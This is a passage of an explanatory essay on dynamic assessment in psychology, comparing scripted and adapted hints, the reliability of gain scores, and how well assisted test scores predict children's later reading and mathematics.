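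Hendriks and colleagues divided their 40 patients into three groups. Fourteen trained with up to four hints per item and gained an average of 3.57 points out of ten. Fifteen practised on the same six items without help and gained 2.60, and 11 only took the first and second tests and gained 2.18. These differences were small enough to be due to chance, but with such small groups the study could easily have missed a real benefit of training. Since patients who only took the tests also improved, most of the trained group's gain might have appeared without hints or extra practice.

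A control group shows only the average gain from practice, so an examiner cannot use it to work out how much of one learner's gain came from help. Suppose children who only practise gain an average of two points on a letter-series test, and Tom, who is given hints, gains four. The hints did not necessarily add two points to Tom's score, because he may have gained all four from practice alone, or none. Testing him again cannot settle this, because he has already had the training and cannot return to his starting point to try practice alone.

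## Should the hints be scripted or adapted to the learner?

Mira and Tom heard the same hints in the same order, whatever mistakes they made. Reuven Feuerstein thought an examiner should instead work out why a learner is failing and choose the help to suit. He built a set of tests called the Learning Potential Assessment Device (LPAD) around this idea. His approach can uncover difficulties that a fixed list of hints would miss, but it makes the result depend heavily on the examiner.

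### Feuerstein's method

Feuerstein defined intelligence as a capacity to change in response to new demands. He thought children develop it largely through mediated learning, in which another person selects and interprets what the child meets. *Cognitive Assessment as a Tool for Exclusion or Inclusion?* (Lebeer and János, 2005) introduces a collection of articles on dynamic assessment. In one of them, the psychologist David Tzuriel illustrates mediated learning with an adult who tells a child how beautiful a flower is and adds that flowers of this type grow in spring. Feuerstein thought that children who get too little mediated learning develop weak habits of thought, such as answering before they have looked properly. He called these deficient cognitive functions and held that people can overcome them at any age with the right help.

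In the same collection, Feuerstein's colleagues Louis Falik and Raphael Feuerstein describe what an LPAD examiner does. The examiner chooses from 16 tests, which include memorising words, drawing a complex figure and solving analogies. When the learner makes a mistake, the examiner tries to work out whether it happened in the phase of taking in the information, working on it, or expressing the answer. Changing one feature of the task can help the examiner find the cause. If a learner fails an analogy in words but solves a similar one in pictures, the trouble probably lies with the words rather than with analogies.

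The examiner then chooses help that fits the diagnosis. Tzuriel suggests making an impulsive child wait before answering and describe the problem aloud. If a child doesn't know a word the task requires, such as "diagonal", the examiner can pause the task to teach it. A child who has found the answer but can't express it needs practice stating and justifying it.

The examiner sets progressively less familiar and more complex problems to judge whether the learner has changed. The examiner then writes a profile of what held the learner back, how much help it took to overcome each obstacle, and how far the improvement spread to other tasks. Falik and Feuerstein compare learners with their own earlier performance rather than with other people. They also look for very small changes, such as quicker or more confident answers, but these are weak evidence because practice alone can produce them.

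Another problem is that the same examiner teaches the learner and judges whether the learner has improved. Falik and Feuerstein want the examiner to be committed to the learner's success and to question, explain and encourage constantly. Even an honest examiner may find it hard to conclude that hours of their own teaching achieved nothing.

Elliott and colleagues report that few psychologists use the LPAD. Critics say that its concepts are unclear, its vocabulary is hard for teachers to follow, and its theory has not kept up with the rest of psychology. It is also doubtful whether correcting deficient functions improves schoolwork. Elliott and colleagues cite a review by Kearns and Fuchs of 50 studies in which struggling pupils received training in cognitive processes, sometimes combined with academic lessons. Few of the studies found that the training worked, and even fewer found that it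 worked without academic lessons. The review weakens the reason for looking for deficient functions, though it covers cognitive training in general and isn't a direct test of Feuerstein's programme. The psychologist Jack Fletcher argues that the best evidence for adapting teaching to the pupil comes from strengths and weaknesses in academic skills.

### One score, two difficulties

An examiner can adapt help without accepting Feuerstein's theory, and there is a good reason to do so, which is that a fixed hint may have nothing to do with the learner's difficulty. Suppose an examiner asks when a film ends if it starts at 6:50 and lasts 95 minutes. The answer is 8:25. The script has three hints:

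1. "An hour has 60 minutes."
2. "Go up to seven o'clock first, then add the minutes that are left."
3. "The film ends at 8:25."

Leila and Sam, two invented learners, both answer 7:45. Sam treated the time as an ordinary number and added 95 to 650. He doesn't know how to carry minutes into hours, and he doesn't learn it from the first two hints. Leila can add times, but she misread 95 as 55, and 55 minutes after 6:50 is 7:45. She already knows the first hint, and when she follows the second she gets 7:45 again. Both need all three hints, the last of which gives the answer, so both get the worst possible score.

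Sam's score reflects a missing skill, while Leila's reflects hints that didn't address her mistake. If the examiner could ask "How did you get that?", Leila would say "fifty-five", he would point to the number, and she would probably give the right answer straight away, without being taught any arithmetic.

If the script began with the hint "Read the question again", Leila might need only that one. But nobody can foresee every mistake, and each extra hint raises the count for learners who need a later one. An examiner without a script can also misjudge a learner. If he assumes that Leila has made Sam's mistake, he may spend ten minutes teaching her to add times. She might then succeed because she reread the question, and he would credit his lesson instead.

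### What a script makes possible

The applied linguists James Lantolf and Matthew Poehner call assessment with a prescribed list of hints "interventionist" and assessment through open dialogue "interactionist". Poehner explains that the results of an interventionist assessment show how much prompting each learner needed. But he notes that the examiner cannot pursue an unexpected problem, and the learner can only respond to the help on offer. In interactionist assessment, learners can also ask for help, turn it down or ask the examiner to clarify it.

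If one examiner had told Leila to reread the question and another had drawn a clock face for Sam, we couldn't tell from their successes who was better at adding times. With a script, both learners hear the same words, and a supervisor can check a recording to see whether the examiner gave each hint at the right moment. But the same words can help one learner more than another, and Leila's first two hints were useless to her.

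Poehner argues that fairness means doing everything possible to support each learner's development, even if some need more time and resources, rather than treating everyone as if they were the same. This is a good principle for teaching, but it works less well when learners are competing for a place on a course, because some would get a more skilful examiner than others.

### Comparing the two kinds of help

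Tzuriel (2000) reports in *Dynamic assessment of young children* that mediation is more effective than other approaches, such as graduated prompts. Two earlier studies of preschool children support this claim.

Vanderbilt University's *Learning Potential Assessment for Preschool Children* (1983) compared mediation, graduated prompts and static assessment among 60 children who had mild intellectual disabilities or were at risk of failing at school. The children who received mediation did better on a transfer task than the other two groups, and training time did not explain the difference.

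Missiuna and Samuels (1989), in *Dynamic Assessment of Preschool Children with Special Needs*, gave children a test of analogies before and after teaching. For 21 children, they adapted the teaching to each child's difficulties and emphasized strategies that would also work elsewhere. Another 16 got scripted instruction when they needed help, whatever their difficulty. The two groups performed almost identically before the teaching. Afterwards the first group did significantly better, while the second had not improved.

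Missiuna and Samuels did not assign the children at random, so the groups may have differed in ways that the first test missed. The two groups also include only 37 of the 43 children in the study. If the other six dropped out for reasons connected with the teaching, the comparison could be misleading.

The published summaries of the two studies give no effect sizes. With groups of 21 and 16, an ordinary comparison of averages is statistically significant only if the averages differ by at least about two-thirds of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. The difference Missiuna and Samuels found was therefore probably at least that large. But significant results from small studies tend to overestimate the true effect, because a smaller observed difference would not have been significant.

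The scripted help may also have been weaker than it needed to be. In the study by Resing and colleagues, even children who practised without any help improved, although they were older and the puzzles were different. Missiuna and Samuels suggest that adapted teaching worked better because it gave children specific rather than general feedback and dealt with the reasons behind a solution. A script could do both, by having the examiner ask every child "Why did you choose that one?" and give a separate comment for each common wrong answer.

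Tzuriel's claim is also about how well the help works, which is different from how well it measures ability. Mediation may raise scores more because it teaches more. If so, a less effective script might show more accurately what the child could do beforehand.

### Would another examiner agree?

An examiner who adapts the help has to decide which functions are deficient, what help to give, when to stop, and what any improvement means. Tzuriel lists these decisions in the collection that Lebeer and János introduced. He accepts that they require "considerable subjective judgment", which makes agreement between examiners essential, and says researchers had not yet studied this agreement enough.

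He had investigated it himself in Tzuriel and Samuels (2000), *Dynamic Assessment of Learning Potential*. The researchers filmed 35 young adolescents taking eight LPAD tests, recording 8 to 15 hours of video per adolescent, and raters judged the recordings. Agreement was moderate for deficient functions and for the types of help given, and lower for "non-intellective factors", which include motivation. It was generally higher when the researchers left out ratings that meant a behaviour could not be observed, so some of the disagreement was about whether the behaviour could be observed at all.

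These results show how far people agree when they watch the same session. A second examiner working with the same adolescent might have asked other questions, given different help and got a different result. Researchers could measure this by assigning learners to examiners at random and seeing how much the results vary between examiners. Scripts should reduce that variation but not remove it, because examiners may still differ in tone of voice or in how long they wait before the next hint.

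### Measuring learners and helping them

Elliott and colleagues distinguish dynamic testing from dynamic assessment by purpose. In dynamic testing, researchers give help in order to measure and understand how people learn and solve problems. In dynamic assessment, which Elliott and colleagues define more narrowly than usual, practitioners examine a learner to decide how to help that learner afterwards. Elliott once travelled overseas to learn from a leading researcher, who showed him a sophisticated range of dynamic tests. When Elliott asked how the tests could support work with children, the researcher replied that this was no concern of his.

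A script suits researchers, who need to compare many learners under similar conditions. Leila's teacher would learn more from hearing that Leila misread a number than that she needed three hints. But the teacher also needs accurate results, because if an examiner wrongly reports that Leila cannot add times, Leila may spend the next month on lessons she doesn't need.

In 2003, Elliott called for controlled studies comparing teaching based on dynamic assessment with teaching based on ordinary tests. Fifteen years later, he and his colleagues reported that nobody had published one, and that support for dynamic assessment still came mainly from case studies. As a guide to teaching, the argument for adapted help is stronger than the argument for scripted hints, but at that point no controlled study had shown that pupils learn more when teachers use the results.

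### Letting a computer adapt the hints

A computer could use fixed rules to adapt hints to each learner's mistakes, so that any two learners who responded in the same way would get the same help. This would also save examiners' time, and Veerbeek and Vogelaar note that people often blame the limited use of dynamic testing on the time and labour it takes. A computer can also record details a busy examiner would miss, such as how long a learner takes over each answer.

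Most progress so far has been in adapting the problems. A computerised adaptive test estimates how much the learner knows, picks the question that should make the estimate most precise, and updates the estimate after each answer. Navarro, Mourgues-Codern and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating Curriculum-Based Dynamic Assessment in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, added graduated prompts to such a test. Their research on reading involved 1,831 pupils in Chile. Of these, 324 pupils in the third to sixth grades took adaptive tests of word forms and sentence structure with prompts. Scores based on these pupils' need for prompts improved predictions of reading competence beyond what static tests could provide.

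This is evidence for adding hints to an adaptive test, but it does not show that adapted hints work better than fixed ones. Navarro and colleagues write that adaptive tests built on mediation have made less progress, partly for technical reasons and partly because designers have to decide what kind of help to offer and how much.

The film problem shows why adapting hints is hard. After Leila failed, an adaptive test might have chosen an easier question about time, but the same script would still have told her that an hour has 60 minutes. To choose a better hint, the program would have to determine why she answered 7:45, and it could not do so from the answer alone because Sam gave the same answer for a different reason. It could ask both learners to type in the length of the film, then send Leila back to the question and teach Sam to carry minutes. But a designer would first have to think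 of misreading as a possible cause, just as someone writing a printed script would.

Hints also complicate the estimate of what a learner knows. Suppose learners who have a skill get 80 per cent of questions right, those who lack it get 20 per cent, and the program starts with a 50 per cent estimate that a learner has the skill. After one wrong answer, the estimate falls to 20 per cent. A right answer to the next question brings it back to 50 per cent. This is reasonable if the learner has not changed, but too low if a hint between the two questions taught her the skill. The designer could make the program raise its estimate after each hint, but would then have to decide in advance how much a hint usually teaches.

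## Can gains from help be measured reliably?

Tom gained four points on the letter-series test and Mira gained two. Practice and luck may each explain part of the difference. A learner who guesses badly on the first test and well on the second will seem to have learned more than one who does the reverse. Psychologists have argued for more than fifty years about whether gain scores are worth using.

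### How two reliable tests can give an unreliable gain

Psychologists express reliability as a number between 0 and 1. It is the share of the variance in scores (the square of their standard deviation) that comes from real differences between people rather than from chance. If two tests have equal variances, and chance errors on one are unrelated to errors on the other, then:

reliability of the gain = (average reliability of the two tests − correlation between them) ÷ (1 − correlation between them)

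Suppose both tests have a reliability of 0.85 and their scores correlate at 0.70. The gain then has a reliability of 0.15 ÷ 0.30, or 0.50. If the tests correlate at only 0.50, the gain has a reliability of 0.35 ÷ 0.50, or 0.70.

Suppose each test has a variance of 1, of which 0.15 is due to chance. The chance errors on the two tests are unrelated, so their variances add when one score is subtracted from the other, and the gain contains 0.30 of chance variance. But subtraction cancels much of the real difference between learners, because someone who is good at letter series tends to do well on both tests. If the two tests correlate at 0.70, the total variance of the gain is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.70 = 0.60, and half of that is chance.

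Suppose Tom and Mira's tests each have a reliability of 0.85 and a standard deviation of two points. Two learners with the same true gain would then have measured gains at least two points apart about one time in five. Tom's lead is therefore weak evidence that he really gained more than Mira.

### The dispute over gain scores

Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, concluded that gain scores are rarely useful, no matter how researchers adjust them. They objected that a gain score depends partly on the errors in the first test. Bad luck on that test lowers a pupil's starting score and so makes the gain larger. A school that chose pupils for special classes by their gains would therefore favour those with low first scores.

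Cronbach and Furby also thought that most researchers who calculate gains don't need them. A researcher who has randomly assigned pupils to two teaching methods can compare their final scores, adjusted for the first test. Someone who wants to measure "learning ability" can use both scores separately and estimate the weight of each from the data. Subtracting one score from the other fixes the weights in advance, and Cronbach and Furby saw little reason to expect those weights to be right.

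Rogosa and Willett (1983), in *Demonstrating the Reliability of the Difference Score in the Measurement of Change*, replied that gains can be reliable when people really change by different amounts. The lecture notes *Critique of Difference Scores* describe the opposite case, in which nobody's true score changes, so every observed gain is due to chance and the reliability of the gain is zero. Reliability would also be zero if everyone truly improved by three points, because there would be no real differences in gain to detect.

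The two worked cases above support this reply. Chance contributed 0.30 to the variance of the gain in both. Real differences in gain contributed 0.30 in the first case and 0.70 in the second. The tests were equally precise, but the learners in the second case differed more in how much they changed. Rogosa later listed the belief that the difference score is "intrinsically unreliable and unfair" as a myth in his *Myths about Longitudinal Research* (1988).

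Rogosa and Willett are right that scores produced by subtraction can be reliable. But if most learners benefit about equally from the help, their gains will be a poor basis for ranking them, and an examiner cannot make those gains differ more. Such gains can still be useful for comparing groups. *Reliability of measurement and power of significance tests based on differences* (1993) explains that reliability depends on the relative sizes of true and chance variance, whereas the power of a significance test depends on their absolute sizes. If hints add three points to everyone's score, researchers can easily detect the average gain even though individual gains have no reliability.

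The simple formula can also underestimate the reliability of a gain. Cronbach and Furby point out that two scores from the same sitting may share errors. A tired child, for example, may do badly on both tests. The shared error raises the correlation between the tests, which lowers the formula's estimate, even though subtracting one score from the other removes that error. Suppose the tests would correlate at 0.60 on separate occasions and 0.70 in one sitting. The reliability of the gain is then (0.85 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.70), or 0.83, rather than the 0.50 that the simple formula gives.

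### Low starters and high starters

Regression to the mean, which may explain part of Vygotsky's puzzle about IQ, can produce gains without any learning. Suppose the learners in Tom and Mira's group averaged four points on the first test. With a reliability of 0.85, the best estimate of a learner's real level lies 15 per cent of the way from the observed score to the average. The estimate is 2.3 for Tom, who scored 2, and 4.85 for Mira, who scored 5. If neither learned anything, we would expect Tom to gain 0.3 points on a second test and Mira to lose 0.15. Regression therefore accounts for 0.45 of the two-point difference between their gains. With a reliability of 0.60, it would account for 1.2 points.

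A test's maximum score, or ceiling, also favours low starters such as Tom, who had more room to improve than Mira. But a learner who scores zero may learn half of what the items require and still score zero.

A study of reading shows how much a ceiling on scores can matter. In *Learning Potential as a Dynamic Component of Academic Intelligence*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) analysed results from 23 Chinese university students, whose brain activity they also recorded. Each student answered five multiple-choice questions alone at each of two levels of English reading, then retried only the ones they had got wrong. If necessary, a computer told them that the answer was wrong, then gave related information, then more explicit help. The average score rose from 45 to 47 on the easier text and from 30 to 41 on the harder one.

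The hints seem to have added 2 points on the easier text and 11 on the harder one, but students had more room to improve on the harder text, where they got 63 of 115 answers wrong, compared with 30 of 115 on the easier text. Some of the improvement also came without hints. Of the 93 questions that students retried, 34 needed no hint, perhaps because a second look was enough or because students inferred from being asked again that their first answer was wrong.

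The 11 points are also hard to reconcile with the scoring rules. A right answer earned three points after the first hint and two after the second. On the harder text, students received only the first hint on 33 questions and went on to the second on eight, so hinted answers could have added at most 115 points, or five per student. The rest must have come from questions they got right without a hint, which have no score in the published rules. On the easier text, the same calculation gives at most 2.2 points, close to the reported rise.

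Students with lower starting scores tended to earn more points from hints, with correlations of −0.78 on the easier text and −0.61 on the harder one. Chen and colleagues interpret this as showing that weaker students with potential benefited more. But students who answered everything correctly got no hints and could earn no hint points, and this limit would produce a negative correlation even if everyone responded to hints equally well. The hints also could not lower a student's total under this scoring, so the statistically significant rise on both texts is weak evidence that they helped.

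Chen and colleagues nevertheless think the hints brought out learning potential better on the easier text. On that text, students tended to need less explicit help on later questions, while on the harder text they needed more. But the later questions may have been easier than the earlier ones on the easier text and harder than the earlier ones on the harder one.

### Separating initial ability from change

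Even without a ceiling effect, equal score gains can reflect different amounts of learning. Going from two right answers to four may require one new idea, while going from seven to nine may require mastering the hardest problems on the test. *A Multidimensional Latent Trait Model for Measuring Learning and Change* (Embretson, 1991) proposed a way to estimate change on a different scale. It builds on Georg Rasch's model, in which the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between a person's ability and the item's difficulty.

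Embretson gives each learner an initial ability, θ₁, and a second number, θ₂, for how much the learner changes between the tests. She calls θ₂ a modifiability. Only θ₁ affects the first test, while the sum of the two affects the second. For an item of difficulty b, the chance of a right answer on the second test is:

P = e^(θ₁ + θ₂ − b) ÷ (1 + e^(θ₁ + θ₂ − b))

Here e is about 2.718. When a learner's ability equals the item's difficulty, the chance is 50 per cent. Suppose three learners with different initial abilities all have a θ₂ of 1, and each test has ten items of difficulty 1. Their expected scores are:

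| Initial ability (θ₁) | First test | Second test | Raw gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 8.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 0.3 |

The first learner gains almost eight times as many points as the third, although the model assigns them the same change. We can conclude that they learned the same amount only if we accept the model's scale, on which an increase of 1 always multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7. This is a sensible convention, but nobody has shown that each increase of 1 takes the same amount of learning.

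For a third test, the model adds another number for the change since the second. Cho, Athay and Preacher (2013), in *Measuring change for a multidimensional test*, warn that a single number for each change may be misleading when a test covers several skills. They extended the approach to estimate change in three mathematical skills separately, using 14 items that 109 pupils answered on three occasions. For one skill, their model produced a perfect correlation between scores on the first and third occasions, which they suspect was an estimation error. Models that estimate more numbers need more data than one class or clinic can usually provide.

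Embretson had a much larger sample in *Measuring and Validating Cognitive Modifiability as an Ability* (1992). She tested 582 Air Force recruits on problems where they had to pick the cube that a flat pattern would fold into. After the first test, the recruits spent about ten minutes on practice items with hinged wooden models, then took a second test. The average gain was 0.50 on the model's scale, which raised an average recruit's chance of success on an item of difficulty zero from 46 to 58 per cent.

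The recruits' estimated change was almost unrelated to their first score, with a correlation of 0.06. This suggests that the model avoided most of the false advantage that raw gains give to people with low first scores. Ceilings remained a problem, however, because the model cannot estimate abilities from scores of zero or full marks. Embretson had to leave 78 recruits out of this analysis because they had such a score on at least one test.

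The model also ranks individuals much as raw gains do. In an earlier analysis, its estimates of change correlated with raw gains at 0.95. Embretson did not expect the model to predict much better than raw scores when everyone takes the same items, and saw more promise in adaptive tests, which can measure very high and very low abilities more precisely.

A better scale does not remove random error either. *The Measurement of Change as the Study of the Rate of Change* shows that, on Rasch's scale, subtracting the first estimate of ability from the second cancels the initial ability but leaves the true change plus the difference between the two estimates' errors. The estimated change also does not identify its cause. In an earlier study, Embretson found that practice alone produced about half the improvement that training with physical models did.

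The same items may also measure something different after help. The recruits could solve some items by comparing the markings on the cube, without mentally folding it. After training, these items became easier relative to the others, and Embretson concluded that the recruits' strategies for the two kinds of item had become more distinct. Part of a gain may therefore come from a change of method rather than an increase in the ability the first test measured.

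### Residual gains and the score after help

Another way to allow for starting level is to calculate a residual gain, which is a learner's second score minus the score expected of learners with the same first score. Suppose Tom and Mira's group averaged four points on the first test and six on the second, with standard deviations of two points and a correlation of 0.70. The expected second score is 4.6 for Tom and 6.7 for Mira. They scored 6 and 7, so their residual gains are 1.4 and 0.3. Tom's gain is still larger, but by 1.1 points rather than two.

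Cronbach and Furby did not consider residual gain a corrected measure of change, because the part of the gain it removes usually includes some real learning. If hints truly help learners with low starting scores most, residual gains will hide that. In this example, residual gains are also only slightly more reliable than raw gains (0.56 versus 0.50). Rogosa's list of myths includes the idea that residual change "cures what ails the difference score".

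A related method tests only whether each person changed more than chance would explain. *Rehab Rounds* describes its use with a card-sorting test. The researchers predicted each person's score on a hypothetical parallel test and checked whether the real second score was too far from the prediction to be due to chance. With the figures for Tom and Mira, including the reliability of 0.85, a second score must be at least about 2.1 points from the prediction to count as a change. Tom's is 3.7 points above the prediction and Mira's is 2.15 points above, so both count as having changed, though Mira barely does.

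An examiner could also ignore the first test and use only the score after help. This avoids the extra error from subtraction, so the score's reliability in the example is 0.85. But the score would be reliable even if the help had no effect, because much of what it measures is the ability the learner started with. Among Embretson's recruits, the second score correlated at 0.75 with initial ability and 0.61 with estimated change.

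### Reliabilities in actual dynamic tests

Published reliabilities often describe the separate tests rather than the gain, and the word "gain" can be misleading. Swanson and Howard (2005), in *Children with Reading Disabilities*, tested 70 children on memory for rhyming words and for numbers in sentences, and reported reliabilities above 0.80 for both tasks. Their "gain score" was the score a child reached with hints, without subtracting the starting score. The choice of measure changes how the 12 children who had reading disabilities without a mathematics disability compare with the whole sample. Their average on the number task rose from 1.50 alone to 3.83 with hints. This rise of 2.33 was larger than the whole sample's 1.60, but their score with hints was slightly below the sample's 3.90.

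Hendriks and colleagues report enough figures to roughly estimate how reliable the gains were among their psychiatric patients. They measured each test's reliability by how consistently patients answered its items, and found 0.79 for the first test and between 0.81 and 0.91 for the second, depending on the group. The trained patients' two scores correlated at 0.61, so the formula gives their gains a reliability between 0.49 and 0.62. For the group that took the two tests with nothing in between, the scores correlated at 0.80, which gives a reliability between 0 and 0.25.

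For the patients who practised without help, the correlation was 0.88 and the formula gives a negative number. Reliability cannot be negative, so this means only that the data show no sign of real differences in how much these patients gained. Hendriks and colleagues describe the high correlations in the two untrained groups as good test-retest reliability. High correlations are good for measuring a stable ability, but they leave little difference between patients' gains for a gain score to measure.

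The pattern fits Rogosa and Willett's argument, since patients who received help should differ more in how much they changed. But the groups were tiny, and the differences between their correlations were not statistically significant. With only 14 trained patients, the data are compatible with a true correlation from about 0.1 to 0.9.

Longer tests would help, because chance errors tend to average out over more items. In the first worked case, doubling the length of both tests would raise the reliability of the gain from 0.50 to 0.67. But Hendriks and colleagues shortened their test after a pilot showed that the original 52-item version was too strenuous for the patients, although it had reliabilities of at least 0.93 in earlier research. Even the shortened version took some patients up to two and a half hours.

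## Does performance with help predict later learning?

A school that tests new pupils in September wants to know which of them will be struggling in June. Vygotsky thought the size of a child's zone of proximal development would help predict this, but he had little evidence. Researchers have since followed several thousand children.

Some of these results show how closely assisted scores correlate with later achievement. Others show incremental validity, which is how much assisted scores improve a forecast that already uses static scores. A dynamic test might correlate strongly with later reading but add nothing to the forecast, because it ranks the children in the same order as a five-minute static test.

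### Correlation and added value

*Concurrent and predictive validity of dynamic assessments of word reading* (Wood, Biggs and Molnar, 2022) combined 34 studies of young children. Scores on dynamic tests correlated at 0.57 with the children's later reading of single words, and at 0.60 with scores on static tests taken at the same time. Static tests seem to predict later reading about as well. *Characteristics of dynamic assessments of word reading skills and their implications* (Wood, Biggs and Molnar, 2023) cites two large reviews of static tests of decoding, the skill of working out a written word from its letters. The reviews found correlations of 0.53 and 0.57 between kindergarten decoding and later word reading.

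How much a dynamic test adds depends on how far it overlaps with the static one. Let d be the dynamic test's correlation with later reading, s the static test's correlation with later reading, and b the correlation between the two tests. Then:

added share of variance = (d − s × b)² ÷ (1 − b²)

If the dynamic test correlates with later reading at 0.57, the static test at 0.53, and the two tests with each other at 0.60, the static test alone accounts for 28 per cent of the variance in later reading and the dynamic test adds another 10 percentage points. If the two tests correlated at 0.90 and the other correlations stayed the same, the dynamic test would add less than 5 points. The three correlations come from different sets of studies, so the 10-point figure is only a rough guide.

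A second static test would also improve the prediction. Suppose a school gives two versions of one static test, each correlating at 0.53 with later reading and at 0.85 with the other version. Adding the second version explains about 2 per cent more of the variance in later reading, because combining two scores cancels some of the chance error. So when a dynamic test adds 1 or 2 per cent, that may be only because the school has tested the children twice.

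### What the reviews found

Caffrey, Fuchs and Fuchs (2008) reviewed 24 studies covering a broad range of achievement. Dixon, Oxley and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic assessment as a predictor of reading development*, report that static and dynamic scores in that review correlated about equally with later achievement. Adding dynamic scores to static ones also improved predictions of reasoning, mathematics, reading and writing. Wood and colleagues, in a 2023 preprint, describe the review more favourably, saying it shows that dynamic tests predict better than static ones. But equal correlations with some added value support giving both tests rather than replacing one with the other. Wiersema (2025), in *The Application of Dynamic Assessment for Performance Prediction in Education*, a master's thesis reviewing 26 studies, also recommends dynamic assessment as a supplement.

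Wood and colleagues point out in their 2022 preprint that the 2008 review also did not analyse reading, mathematics and general cognition separately, and that it grouped bilingual children with children at risk of failing. An average over such different cases may not describe any of them well.

Dixon and colleagues therefore looked only at studies of reading that had taken static scores into account. They found 18, published between 1992 and 2020. Each study had between 38 and 1,988 children, with a median of 120. The table gives the share of variance that dynamic tests explained beyond static scores. Phonological awareness is the ability to notice and manipulate the sounds in words, and morphological awareness is the same ability with meaningful parts of words, such as "un-" and "-ing".

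| What the dynamic test taught | Later outcome | Variance added |
|---|---|---|
| Phonological awareness or decoding | Accuracy of word reading | 1–21% |
| Phonological awareness or decoding | Speed of word reading | Typically 1–9% |
| Morphological awareness | Reading comprehension | 4–33.4% |
| Decoding (one test) | Reading comprehension | 1% |
| Memory for pairs involving made-up words (one test) | Reading made-up words | 6% |

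The dynamic test adds no more than a repeated static test might at the bottom of these ranges, but it improves the prediction a great deal at the top. The share it adds also depends on which static tests each study used, because poor static tests leave more for the dynamic test to explain.

The largest recent meta-analysis, *Dynamic assessments of word reading skills* (Wood, Biggs and Molnar, 2024), pooled 192 results from 35 studies and found an average of 0.49, calculated from correlations between dynamic scores and measures of word reading. If that figure is a correlation, dynamic scores account for about 24 per cent of the variance in reading. Static scores could account for much of the same variance, and the meta-analysis does not address how much dynamic scores add.

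### Which tests predict best

Tests with scripted help seem to predict later learning better than tests with adapted help. Wood and colleagues report that the 2008 review found this across several abilities. Among the scripted tests in their own set of 35 studies, graduated prompts correlated more strongly with reading than teaching followed by a retest did. Tests with made-up words such as "meeb" also correlated more strongly with reading than tests with real words, which a child may recognise by sight without decoding them. Whether a person or a computer gave the test made no significant difference.

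This need not contradict Tzuriel's claim for adapted mediation, which was about how well the help works. Hint counts have an advantage over gain scores in prediction that has little to do with learning. A child who can already do the task needs no hints, so the count partly reflects unaided ability, which predicts reading by itself. A gain score subtracts that ability and is often less reliable.

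The comparison between formats is also indirect. *Does Dynamic Assessment Offer An Alternative Approach to Identifying Reading Disorder?* (Dixon, Oxley and Nash, 2022) reviewed 15 studies that used dynamic tests to identify children with serious reading difficulties, none of which examined whether the format affected the results. When researchers compare one study's hint counts with another study's retest scores, the children and the reading measures usually differ too.

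The reviews disagree about whether it matters which skill the test teaches. In the 2022 preprint, Wood and colleagues found that dynamic tests predicted later reading about equally well whether they taught phonological awareness, decoding or the sounds of individual symbols. In the 2023 preprint, tests that taught phonological awareness or decoding correlated significantly more strongly with word reading than tests that taught symbol sounds. The results may differ because the 2022 analysis separated current from later performance, while the 2023 analysis covered word reading measures generally. In their review of reading disorder, Dixon and colleagues found that dynamic tests identified struggling readers more accurately when the skill taught was closer to reading, and most accurately when it was decoding. A teacher who wants to predict reading would therefore probably do better with a test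 that teaches something like reading, even if a puzzle looks like a purer measure of the ability to learn.

### Predicting first-grade mathematics

How well a test predicts later learning depends as much on the outcome measured as on the test itself. Seethaler, Fuchs and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting First Graders’ Development of Calculation versus Word-Problem Performance*, followed 184 first graders through a school year. Near the start, they gave the pupils a dynamic test, in which they taught unfamiliar mathematics and recorded how much help each pupil needed to learn it. They also gave static tests of language, reasoning, general mathematics and quantity discrimination (picking the larger of two numbers). Near the end of the year, they tested the pupils on calculation and word problems.

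The best single predictor of calculation was quantity discrimination, which accounted for 8.84 per cent of the explained variance, and the best predictor of performance on word problems was the dynamic test. Even the best predictor may add little to what the other tests explain, because pupils who do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others.

The difference between the two outcomes makes sense. A pupil can get better at sums such as 8 + 5 by becoming quicker with numbers, and a brief test of number comparison may show who has a head start. Solving a word problem is more like learning unfamiliar mathematics with help, because the problem can describe a situation the pupil has never met, and the pupil has to work out which numbers to combine and how.

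Another explanation is that the dynamic test partly measures how well a pupil follows spoken explanations. Seethaler and colleagues allowed for language with a separate test, but one test is unlikely to capture everything a pupil needs to follow a lesson. The National Center on Improving Literacy's *Dynamic Assessment for Identifying English Learner's Risk for Mathematics Disabilities* describes a study of 392 first graders who were learning English. Among those who mainly spoke Spanish, a dynamic mathematics test predicted later calculation better when they took it in Spanish. Across all the pupils, the English version still predicted both calculation and word problems. If some learners cannot fully understand the help, differences in scores will still partly reflect things the test is not meant to measure.

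### When beginners all score zero

At the start of school, most children who have not yet learned to read will get every item on a static reading test wrong, however quickly they are going to learn. Psychologists call this a floor effect. Because these children all get the lowest score, the test cannot predict which of them will have trouble.

Suppose 100 children take a reading test in September and 70 score zero. By June, 15 of those 70 still cannot read simple words, while everyone else can. If the school had given extra lessons to every child with a zero, it would have reached all 15, but also 55 children who did not need them.

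Now suppose the school spends ten minutes teaching the 70 children three invented letters, then asks them to read short words written with those letters. It picks the 25 who learn least, and these include 13 of the 15 who will struggle. The school misses two children but cuts the number of unnecessary places from 55 to 12. It still finds 87 per cent of the struggling readers, and Dixon and colleagues note that researchers widely treat 80 per cent as the minimum for a screening test.

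Dixon and colleagues describe a German test in which children learn that certain strings of dots and dashes stand for the syllables "ta" and "ma", and then read longer strings. The symbols are new to all the children, so those whose parents taught them the alphabet have less of an advantage. *Try a little bit of teaching* (2017) reports a study that followed 171 children from kindergarten to the end of first grade. In that study, a dynamic test of decoding significantly improved the prediction of reading difficulties, even after the researchers had accounted for a wide range of standard tests.

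Dynamic tests can improve predictions of later learning by only a small amount. In *Development of First-Graders' Word Reading Skills*, 105 first graders learned sounds for unfamiliar Chinese characters, blended them into words and tried to infer a spelling rule. For pupils with poor phonological awareness, the dynamic test accounted for 3.5 per cent of the variance in later reading that the other measures had missed.

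If floor effects explain part of the advantage, it should shrink as children learn to read and their static scores spread out. Two reviews fit this prediction. Wood and colleagues found in 2024 that dynamic tests correlated more strongly with reading at ages four to seven than at eight and nine. Dixon and colleagues found that dynamic tests of decoding and phonological awareness became less useful with age, as static tests explained more of the outcome.

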